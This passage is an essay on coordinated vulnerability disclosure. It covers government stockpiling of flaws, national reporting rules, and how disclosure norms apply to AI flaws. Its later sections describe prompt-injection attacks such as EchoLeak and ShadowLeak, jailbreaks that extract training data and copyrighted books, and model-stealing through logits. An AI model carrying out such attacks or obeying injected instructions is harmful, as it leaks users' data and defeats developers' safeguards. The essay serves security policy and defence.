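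The number of other people an organisation can protect is a fairer test than its size for deciding who hears about a flaw first. By that test, a volunteer who packages software for thousands of servers should be told before a bank that will mostly protect itself. OpenAI's emphasis on a protective role is consistent with this, but its requirement that recipients can handle sensitive information may exclude the volunteer. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidized AI access for organisations that run critical services with few security resources, according to ITHome's *影响约 70% 网站：PHP 高危漏洞被修复*. That could help them respond to flaws, but it doesn't give them early notice.

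Users of older PHP versions can be left out even when the list works. When the flaws became public, 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that no longer received support, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The Foundation supplied source-code fixes for a few of these versions, but someone still had to build and install them. Companies that sell extended support had packages for much older versions. Ondřej Surý, the part-time PHP packager, also provided patched packages for versions as old as 5.6.

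Early access for security companies carries another risk, because the technical details they need to write their defences could leak to attackers. Microsoft has long shared such details with partners shortly before its monthly patches. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint around the time that Microsoft released its first patches, and Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details. Microsoft did not confirm a leak. The suspicion rested mainly on timing, and there were other explanations, since a researcher had demonstrated an attack at a hacking contest that May and the first patches were incomplete. A leak was at least possible, as Microsoft had expelled a Chinese company from the partner programme in 2012 for breaching its confidentiality agreement. After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration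 exploit code to some Chinese partners and gave them written descriptions instead.

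## Governments that withhold flaws or require reports of them

A government that wants to use a flaw for spying or policing doesn't tell the vendor, because it needs the flaw to stay unpatched. Unlike an embargo, which ends when the patch is ready, this secrecy has no deadline. Some governments also require vendors to report flaws to them, so officials learn of flaws without having to find them.

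### Why a state keeps a flaw secret

Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, argued in 2017 that the American government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Governments have also turned to hacking tools for a narrower purpose, getting police into a suspect's phone when encryption keeps them out, and companies now hunt for flaws to supply to governments (Ofonagoro, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, 2026).

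Suppose an agency had found the archive flaw before the researcher did. It could use the flaw to read one arms dealer's files, but the other customers, including the dentist's practice, would remain vulnerable to anyone else who found it. A finder who waits for a patch keeps the flaw secret to protect those customers, whereas the agency would leave them exposed for other people's benefit. The intelligence may be worth the risk, but the customers who bear that risk can't judge this for themselves, and many of them live in other countries.

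### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. According to Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014. That year, Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known of the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. Intelligence officials denied it and revealed the process to show that they would have disclosed such a serious flaw.

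They didn't mention that agencies had hardly used the review process. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and that it did so internally. A lawsuit made the first charter public in 2016. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that pressure for more openness grew after the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's hacking tools. The government published a new charter in November 2017.

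The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The review board has members from the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA, which has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, acts as the board's secretariat.

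An agency that finds a flaw sends the secretariat a description and a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which have five days to respond. If they can't agree, the board votes. An annex to the charter lists what its members should consider:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a patch.
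- **Operations:** how valuable the flaw is to spies, police or the armed forces, and whether they could get the same result another way.
- **Business:** what would happen to the government's relations with companies if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- **Foreign relations:** the same question about other countries.

The charter doesn't assign weights to these considerations. Katie Moussouris, who devised Microsoft's disclosure policy, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists and that even vendors often don't know how many medical devices or bank machines contain their code. A board with less information than the vendor will struggle to judge the risk to the public.

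If the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board votes to withhold, it reviews the flaw again a year later, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign states are using it. The board can also choose something in between, such as warning selected organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

The biggest gap in the board's review is that agencies need not submit flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a similar understanding. They must tell the board's members how many flaws they leave out, but need not tell the public. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has good reason to insist on such an agreement. Flaws sold this way are the ones other buyers are most likely to have, so the exemption removes some of the most dangerous cases from review.

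### What the published count shows

The only official count that appears to be public is for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counts 39 flaws disclosed to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new to the process, and the board had earlier decided to withhold the other 10.

U.S. law requires such an appendix every year, including the number of disclosed flaws known to have been patched. The appendix gives that number as unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect it, so we can't tell how many of the 39 disclosures made anyone safer. The law also lets the government keep the number of flaws submitted for review classified, so the public can't calculate what share the board withholds.

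Officials used to claim that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If the 39 disclosed flaws were 90 per cent of the year's decisions, the board would have withheld about four. But the board had previously withheld ten of the 39, which casts some doubt on the claim. If the number of withheld flaws stayed constant that year, the board must have withheld at least ten new ones to replace those ten. It would then have disclosed at most 29 of 39 new flaws at first review, or 74 per cent. The 90 per cent claim could still be true if the number of withheld flaws fell that year, or if officials counted flaws that they disclose eventually.

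The process is also easy to change because only its reporting duties are required by law. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zetter he could easily imagine a new administration switching the default from disclosing flaws to keeping them secret.

### "Nobody but us"

American officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for flaws that they believe only their own agencies can exploit. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. If such flaws exist, keeping them secret does users little harm.

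The claim that nobody else will find or exploit a flaw is plausible when exploiting it requires enormous computing power or physical access to undersea cables. It is much weaker for an ordinary software mistake, which takes only skill and patience to find. RAND estimates that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of such flaws a year. At that rate, a single flaw has about a 34 per cent chance of being rediscovered within seven years. If an agency held 50 flaws, for example, others would find about three a year on average, with a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year. The agency wouldn't know which, because a rival state that found a flaw would also keep it secret.

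Those figures come from before AI tools were common. In May 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* cited Google's first report of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day. It also noted that two kits of iPhone exploits, Coruna and DarkSword, had reached organized criminals. Apple's iOS has long been the standard example of a system that only a few well-funded groups could break into. Criminals can evidently get hold of such flaws, though the kits don't prove that they can find them unaided.

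An agency can also reveal a flaw to its target by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had begun using variants of NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years, and that its staff had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. If the report is right, the NSA first decided to keep it secret when, by Daniel's account, no other agency had a say.

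The Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit on 14 April. On 12 May WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped it by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading. Flashpoint (2017) reported that a second destructive program, NotPetya, spread through the same kind of Windows weakness.

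The attackers got the flaw through theft, and no one is known to have discovered it independently before the leak, so the case doesn't prove, as people often claim, that others will find what a government hides. A theft can reveal a whole collection of flaws at once, with finished exploits, however hard the flaws were to find, whereas rediscovery usually reveals one flaw to one other party, who must still write an exploit. Suppose the agency with 50 flaws has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing them all. It then loses an average of one flaw a year to theft and about three to rediscovery, but the rare theft may do far more harm because everybody gets all 50 on the same day.

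A flaw may qualify as "nobody but us" because it is hard to find, but it stops qualifying once somebody steals the exploit. Officials therefore have to judge both how hard the flaw is to find and how well they guard their tools, and they have an obvious reason to be optimistic about both.

Defenders of the NSA argue that slow updating was also to blame, because a patch had existed for 59 days before WannaCry. But the agency warned Microsoft only after the theft, leaving little time. If it had done so five years earlier, users would have had years to install the patch, and many of the old machines would have gone out of use.

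### China's 48-hour rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. Article 7 requires companies that provide hardware or software in China to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The duty applies whether or not a patch exists or anyone has used the flaw in an attack, so the ministry learns of most flaws while they can still be exploited.

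The rules encourage independent finders to report to the ministry but don't require it. Article 9 generally bars them from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a patch, releasing tools designed to exploit it, or giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. A Chinese researcher could still report the archive flaw to a foreign company that makes the server, but not to CERT/CC.

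Critics suspect that China's spies use the reports. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 noted that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days in the year after the rule took effect, and judged that the rule had probably contributed. This is weak evidence because it depends on timing and includes only detected attacks. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports can pass from the ministry to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This gives the spies an opportunity to use the reports, but nobody outside the Chinese government has shown that a particular report led to a particular attack.

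There is better evidence that the rule changed how companies behave. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, to the library's maintainers. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Any Chinese firm would have learned that telling only the maintainer is risky.

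### The EU's reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The requirement therefore doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher reports in good faith and nobody has attacked.

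The manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The July 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, advised companies to check that they could meet these deadlines. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) said that ENISA's reporting platform would open without a way to submit reports automatically, so staff would have to fill in web forms while dealing with an attack.

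When the researcher tells the maker of the file server about the archive flaw, EU law doesn't require the company to report it. Chinese law requires a report within two days if the company provides the product in China. If a customer later finds a malicious archive on its own server and tells the company, the company then has 24 hours to report the flaw under EU law.

More than 50 security experts objected to the draft law in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live list of unpatched flaws, which would tempt spies and thieves. They also wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks. If each of 27 national teams had an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 24 per cent.

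The harm from such a breach depends on what is in the store. The EU's store contains flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. The first warning can be brief, and a national team may delay passing on a report if sharing it would create a security risk. The Chinese store probably contains many flaws that no attacker has found, so a thief would learn more from it. The objection is therefore much stronger against China's rule. It still applies to the EU's rule to some extent, because a flaw that one careful spy uses against ten targets becomes more dangerous if a criminal gang steals the report.

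### Deadlines for installing patches

Some governments have set patching deadlines for those who run vulnerable systems. India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) expects organisations to patch internet-facing flaws under active attack within 12 hours, exposed critical flaws within a day and high-severity flaws within five days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*. In Verizon's figures, the median time to fix a known exploited flaw is 43 days, 86 times the 12-hour limit.

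Andrey Lukashenkov of Vulners, a company that sells vulnerability data, told the magazine that such limits conflict with time zones, approval procedures and testing in large organisations, and could lead to rushed fixes that break things. There is also evidence for CERT-In's position. Vendors told the head of security at the drug company Bayer that attackers sometimes need only six hours and 40 minutes after a patch comes out to exploit the flaw. That figure is second-hand and describes the fastest attacks, but if it is roughly right, a company that tests a patch for ten days is exposed for most of that time. For most organisations, switching off the vulnerable service for a day is a more realistic way to meet a 12-hour limit than installing an untested patch.

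A June 2026 directive from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, similarly gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most critical entries in its catalogue of flaws known to be exploited.

| Rule | Who must act | Flaws covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 | Companies providing products in China | Any flaw in their products | 48 hours to report |
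| EU, 2026 | Manufacturers selling in the EU | Flaws under active attack | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix |
| India, CERT-In | Organisations running the systems | Exploited, critical and high-severity flaws | 12 hours, one day or five days to patch |
| United States, CISA directive | Federal civilian agencies | Flaws known to be exploited | As little as three days to patch |

### The American clearinghouse

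The United States doesn't require companies in general to report flaws. Instead, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) told the Treasury to consult the NSA and CISA and set up a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check what participants find, and help decide which patches come first, but it can't make a company fix anything. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle.

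*Policy Pulse* objected in June that the order didn't explain how AI-found flaws would reach the people who could fix them. CISA has since partly answered this objection. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes. If the system works, it could save maintainers from reading duplicate reports. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

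When Gold Eagle launched, the government had not announced who would run it from day to day or how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A collection of fresh, confirmed flaws in critical software would be at least as attractive to thieves as the EU's. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that the law shielding companies from liability when they share such information would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

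The order also doesn't mention the Equities Process. The 2017 charter applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw that isn't public, which on a plain reading would include many flaws sent to Gold Eagle. Nothing in the order prevents the NSA from learning of a flaw there and arguing that the government should keep it secret for its own use. That may never happen, because an agency that exploited a company's report would probably never get another. The government would lose little by promising in writing not to use reports this way, and companies would have more reason to take part.

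### Arguments for keeping and for disclosing

The best argument for keeping flaws secret is that some targets can't be reached any other way. An agency can attack careless organisations through publicly known flaws, because many never install patches, but a hostile government's missile programme probably updates its machines. This argument supports keeping a few flaws for a few targets, but not holding a large stock for years in case it proves useful.

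Supporters of police hacking add that breaking into one suspect's phone is better than forcing every phone maker to weaken its encryption. This is a good reason to prefer hacking, but the phone maker's other customers stay exposed to the flaw while the police keep it secret. The argument is therefore more convincing if the police report the flaw soon after using it.

Defenders of retention also argue that rival states won't disclose the flaws they hold, so an agency that discloses its own loses a capability and gets nothing in return. Critics reply that the patch also takes the flaw away from any rival that has found it, which protects the agency's own citizens. The size of this benefit depends on how many of the agency's flaws its rivals have also found. If they have found few, disclosure mostly reduces the agency's own capabilities.

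AI may increase the overlap. Ofonagoro reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that vendors could use AI to find and patch flaws before anyone exploits them, leaving governments with fewer. The Atlantic Council expects AI to make zero-days cheaper for spyware companies to find. Both could happen. More people would then find flaws and each flaw would last less time, so a withheld flaw would be worth less to the agency and be more dangerous to everyone else. Healey and Daniel (2026) concluded in *After the Flood* that the American process must change because of the coming flood of AI-found flaws.

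The board could review withheld flaws more often. If outsiders find 5.7 per cent of them a year, they will find few between annual reviews. If outsiders found half of them a year, the chance that someone else had found a given flaw by its next review would be 50 per cent with annual reviews and about 16 per cent with quarterly ones. The government could also set a maximum term, after which an agency must disclose a flaw unless the president personally approves an extension. A one-year limit would have ended the secrecy around the flaw that EternalBlue exploited at least four years before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

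## Whether the norm fits flaws in AI systems

Under the norm, a finder keeps a hard-to-find flaw secret until a fix exists. Most flaws in ordinary software can be fixed, so even an agency that hoards one could end the danger by telling the vendor. For many flaws in AI models, nobody knows how to write a complete fix, so a finder who waits for one may wait indefinitely.

An AI flaw is a fault in an AI model or product that can cause harm, even if a security specialist would not call it a vulnerability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. This definition usefully covers bias as well as security breaches, but it can be applied only if the developer has written down what the model is for.

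### Five kinds of AI flaw

The norm's two questions have different answers for different kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Who else could find it? | Can a fix arrive first? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in an AI product | Security researchers, increasingly with AI tools | Usually, if the vendor still maintains the product |
| Injected instructions | Anyone who tests AI agents | Often for one route, not for the underlying weakness |
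| Jailbreak | Many users, if it is simple | Often for one method, not for all of them |
| Leak of training data | Users may stumble on it, but few can prove it | The developer can block a method, but the data stay in the model |
| Harmful or biased behaviour | The people it affects, if they compare experiences | Sometimes, by retraining the model |

The norm fits ordinary bugs in AI systems well. Programmers who use AI coding agents can lock an add-on to a version that somebody has reviewed. In May 2026, researchers at AIR found that four popular agents didn't check that they had loaded the locked version, so an attacker could substitute malicious code. AIR told the vendors in June. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had patched their agents, Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring its agent instead of fixing it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major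 AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

Amazon was also slow to fix a flaw in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. Zenity Labs reported the flaw in December 2025. Amazon fixed one part by February 2026 but left overly broad permissions in place until at least September, according to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*. Both cases involved familiar problems, such as a flaw shared by several vendors and a partial fix.

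In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent may obey them as if they came from its user. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that a program can check whether a database query has the right form, but natural language is too flexible for such a check. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in ten days, each in a different way but all through the same underlying flaw. This suggests that skilled people can find such attacks quickly, though it doesn't show how quickly a novice could.

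A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer has trained it to refuse or used filters to block. The user is the attacker and does not want to install a fix, so whoever runs the model has to impose one.

Harmful or biased behaviour fits the norm worst, because there may be no attacker. Suppose a model turns out to be biased against a group its auditors never tested. Cattell and colleagues argue that the vendor deserves a chance to respond, but members of the group need to know so they can adapt how they use the model. They can adapt without a fix, and publication gives a criminal little to exploit, so a long period of secrecy is hard to justify.

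It is harder to establish that the flaw is real. Developers expect a spam filter to miss some emails, so a single missed email isn't worth reporting, but a reliable way around the filter is. Claims of bias need a fair sample, because a selective one can make a good model look bad. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a vendor might reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't verify. Anyone who finds this kind of flaw should use any delay before publication to check the evidence.

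Some attacks combine an ordinary software fault, which the developer can fix, with an AI agent's tendency to obey instructions it reads. In September 2026 Check Point Research described how one ChatGPT account could leave instructions in an internal storage service, where another account's agent would read them and pass on its user's Gmail messages. OpenAI closed that path, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. The fix doesn't stop agents from obeying instructions that reach them another way.

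### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also used arguments from computer security. Researchers at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a generator of fake news, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed something to study.

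Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that conclusions drawn from software might not hold for AI. Their argument has four main premises:

- Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and may install itself.
- Attackers will often find a software flaw without help, because there is a constant supply of them. A scientific discovery is usually harder to make independently.
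- AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognize each other by voice. Nobody can issue a patch for that.
- Tools that detect AI output are only a partial defence. Attackers can train their systems to evade them, and detecting fake voices might require surveillance of everybody's calls.

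Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a "significant fraction of cases" and more often than publishing software flaws would. They considered only security and accepted that the other benefits of open science might outweigh the harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe also asked which attackers benefit from publication. The most capable can find the method themselves, and the least capable can't use it even if it is published. Publication helps those in between, in what they call the Goldilocks zone. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 potential attackers could discover a method alone and 400 could use it with published working code. Publishing the code then adds 350 attackers. If only 120 could use a written description, publishing that instead adds 70. Since 2020, AI assistants have probably increased both the number of people who can discover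 methods and the number who can use published ones. This makes publication more harmful only if the second number has grown by more than the first.

### Objections to the argument

Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly writing about AI as a weapon, not about flaws in AI products. The fake telephone call used AI to exploit a human habit. In a prompt-injection attack, the flaw is in the AI product, and its developer can at least try to fix it. Their argument therefore applies best to jailbreaks that help someone harm third parties, and hardly at all to ordinary bugs. In an appendix, they suggest that their framework also covers defects in the technology, but note that fixing the technology then becomes a key solution.

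The comparison also overstates how quickly software flaws get fixed. More than half of the affected PHP servers still lacked the patch weeks after its release, whereas the operator of a hosted AI service can change it for every customer at once. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's own framework, this kind of central control favours publication. I think this is the best objection to their conclusion for hosted products, though it is weak when the operator can't find a change that works.

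Publishing a flaw can also help people who have no fix for it. A company that learns its AI assistant may obey instructions in hostile emails can disconnect the assistant from its mail. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the value of such warnings because people who learn to distrust what they read may also distrust true information. This is a good objection to warnings about fake news, but it carries little weight when a company is deciding which files an assistant may open.

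Opponents also argued that secrecy was futile. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show how easy it was. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that many people who can rebuild a system from a paper could never have had the original idea. They also thought researchers shouldn't justify publishing on the grounds that somebody else soon will, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a profession writing its rules, but a single finder can't make others follow it. If another team will publish next month, staying silent delays publication by only a month.

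### ChatGPT's training data

On 11 July 2023 a researcher noticed that an odd instruction made ChatGPT behave strangely. By 31 July the researcher's group had worked out that some of the resulting text came from the model's training data. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data for about $200. Some of the output contained real people's contact details. As far as the researchers could tell, the attack worked only on the model then behind ChatGPT.

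In early August several independent researchers noticed the same odd behaviour, and at least one described it on social media, but none realized that the model was repeating its training data. Anybody could have typed the instruction, but proving that the output was training data required a nine-terabyte collection of web text to compare it with. The 90-day wait was reasonable because the most important fact, that the model was leaking training data, was still secret, although an attacker who saw the public posts might have guessed it.

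OpenAI's fix was incomplete. After publication, 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that ChatGPT refused the instruction. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* found no leak through OpenAI's own programming interface either, but a copy of the model on Microsoft's cloud service still produced stray text. Its journalist couldn't confirm that the text was training data.

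The other, more fundamental gap was that patching an exploit may not fix the vulnerability. The researchers' paper, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, makes this distinction. A filter can block one instruction, but the model still contains the passages it memorized, and a different method might retrieve them.

This prediction has held up, although the models and methods have changed. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four companies' models would reproduce copyrighted books. In its best run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4.1. Google's and xAI's models reproduced 70 per cent or more without a jailbreak. These settings were favourable to extraction, and most experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

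The researchers told all four companies on 9 September 2025 and said they would wait 90 days. Three acknowledged the report. At the deadline the method still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers published anyway. I think that was right because publication did little harm and authors and courts had a strong interest in knowing what the models contain, not because 90 days is the custom. Someone who wants a pirated novel has easier ways to get one. Publishing would have been harder to defend if the method had extracted medical records.

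### Part of a production model

A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary that can exceed 30,000 entries. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so the scores follow a pattern that reveals the list's length and, with enough queries, the contents of the model's final layer.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000. The layer is only a small part of a model, but companies had kept even its size secret.

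This disclosure followed the norm closely. The researchers warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and some that weren't vulnerable to this attack, in case a variant worked on them. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting its models' parameters, and deleted the data after OpenAI helped check the result. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

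*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), published the same month, described the same weakness but argued that its benefits outweighed the harm to providers, because customers could use the leak to detect when a company had changed a model. The paper argued that providers did not need to change their interfaces, and noted that the more effective defences were expensive or tended to disable useful features.

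Two papers reported the flaw within a month, so any strong research group could probably have found it, and a long period of secrecy would probably have failed. The disagreement also shows that whether something is a flaw depends on whose interests count. The secret belonged to the companies, and their customers lost little when it came out. A finder who waits in such a case is mainly protecting the vendor, which is a weaker reason for delay than protecting users.

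Providers have not permanently closed off this kind of leak. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) showed that rounding in a computer's arithmetic can reveal information about a model's scores that exact arithmetic would hide, even if the interface returns only words. It also showed that changing the order of certain calculations suppresses the leak. Providers can therefore fix this variant with little effort if someone tells them about it.

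### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered that an attacker could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee, who did not have to click on anything. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads its user's mail and files, could follow instructions hidden in the email and send confidential information to the attacker.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately that month. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs published its research. Under a strict 90-day deadline, the details would have come out in April, before the fix was complete.

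Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the American government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the company was best placed to know of any attacks but also had an interest in reporting none.

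Reddy and Gujral credit coordinated disclosure with preventing harm. Disclosure probably helped, because the attack needed only an email address and the fix reached everyone at once. But the fix blocked only one way of attacking one product. Researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's own security software might have recorded nothing.

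EchoLeak's CVE number was itself a change. Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that hosted services rarely received them.

### How the differences change the decision

**Partial fixes.** The earlier model assumed that a patch ends the harm. Suppose instead that the fix prevents only a share *f* of it. Quiet attackers who know the flaw then do (1 − *f*)*s* units of harm a day, and a published flaw does (1 − *f*)*H*. Publishing therefore adds at least

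(1 − *f*)(*H* − *s*)

units a day. If the fix is complete, *f* is 1 and publication adds nothing, which is why the norm treats the arrival of a patch as the end of the wait. With the same invented values as before, *s* = 1 and *H* = 5, a fix that prevents 70 per cent of the harm leaves publication adding 1.2 units a day for as long as people use the system.

This favours withholding the method even after the developer has done its best, unless publication would lead to much better defences. In the example, quiet attacks do at most 0.3 units of harm a day, so publication reduces harm only if it helps developers prevent more than 94 per cent of the harm that would otherwise follow. That is a high standard for one paper, but a body of published research might meet it over several years.

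**Attacks that work on several systems.** The 2023 attack worked on one model, while Ahmed and colleagues' procedure worked to some extent on all four companies' systems. If a flaw affects four developers and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of fixing it before the deadline, the chance that all four will do so is only 41 per cent. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that coordination is particularly hard when a flaw affects several AI systems at once. A finder should therefore test other models before reporting, tell more developers and publish fewer details while some systems remain exposed.

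Whoever finds a flaw should also tell companies that run somebody else's model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes AI testers for focusing on models and neglecting the systems around them. The stray text from Microsoft's copy of ChatGPT's model shows why those systems matter, because the same model behaved differently depending on who hosted it. Telling more people also raises the risk of a leak, so a flaw that affects many systems can't stay secret for long.

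AI systems can behave unpredictably, so a jailbreak may fail a thousand times and then work. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 automated attempts to get past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards in the Harry Potter test and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An engineer who tries to reproduce the problem 20 times has a 98 per cent chance of failing every time.

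A low success rate is good protection when the attacker gets only one chance, as with a hostile email that the victim might notice. If the attacker can easily retry, it protects poorly, and the finder should treat the flaw as reliable. A low success rate also makes fixes hard to verify, because an engineer would need about 3,000 consecutive failed attacks to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen below one in a thousand. A fixed publication date avoids endless argument over whether the flaw is gone, but it may arrive before anybody knows whether the fix worked.

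Some flaws in AI systems take little skill to exploit. Ahmed and colleagues used a simple published jailbreak on two of the four models, and it worked so readily that they tried nothing more sophisticated on them. If ordinary users can find a flaw, it won't stay secret for long, which favours a short wait. But they can also exploit it as soon as they read about it, without writing any code, so publication does more harm per day than it would for a difficult browser flaw. The finder can gain time by reporting the flaw immediately. The group that studied ChatGPT understood the flaw 30 days before telling OpenAI, while other people were already discussing the behaviour in public.

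Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't recall or update the copies. A company that uses one may install a safer version, but someone who wants harmful output will keep the old one. Nasr and colleagues sent early drafts to the makers of the open models they studied, but this couldn't protect copies that people had already downloaded.
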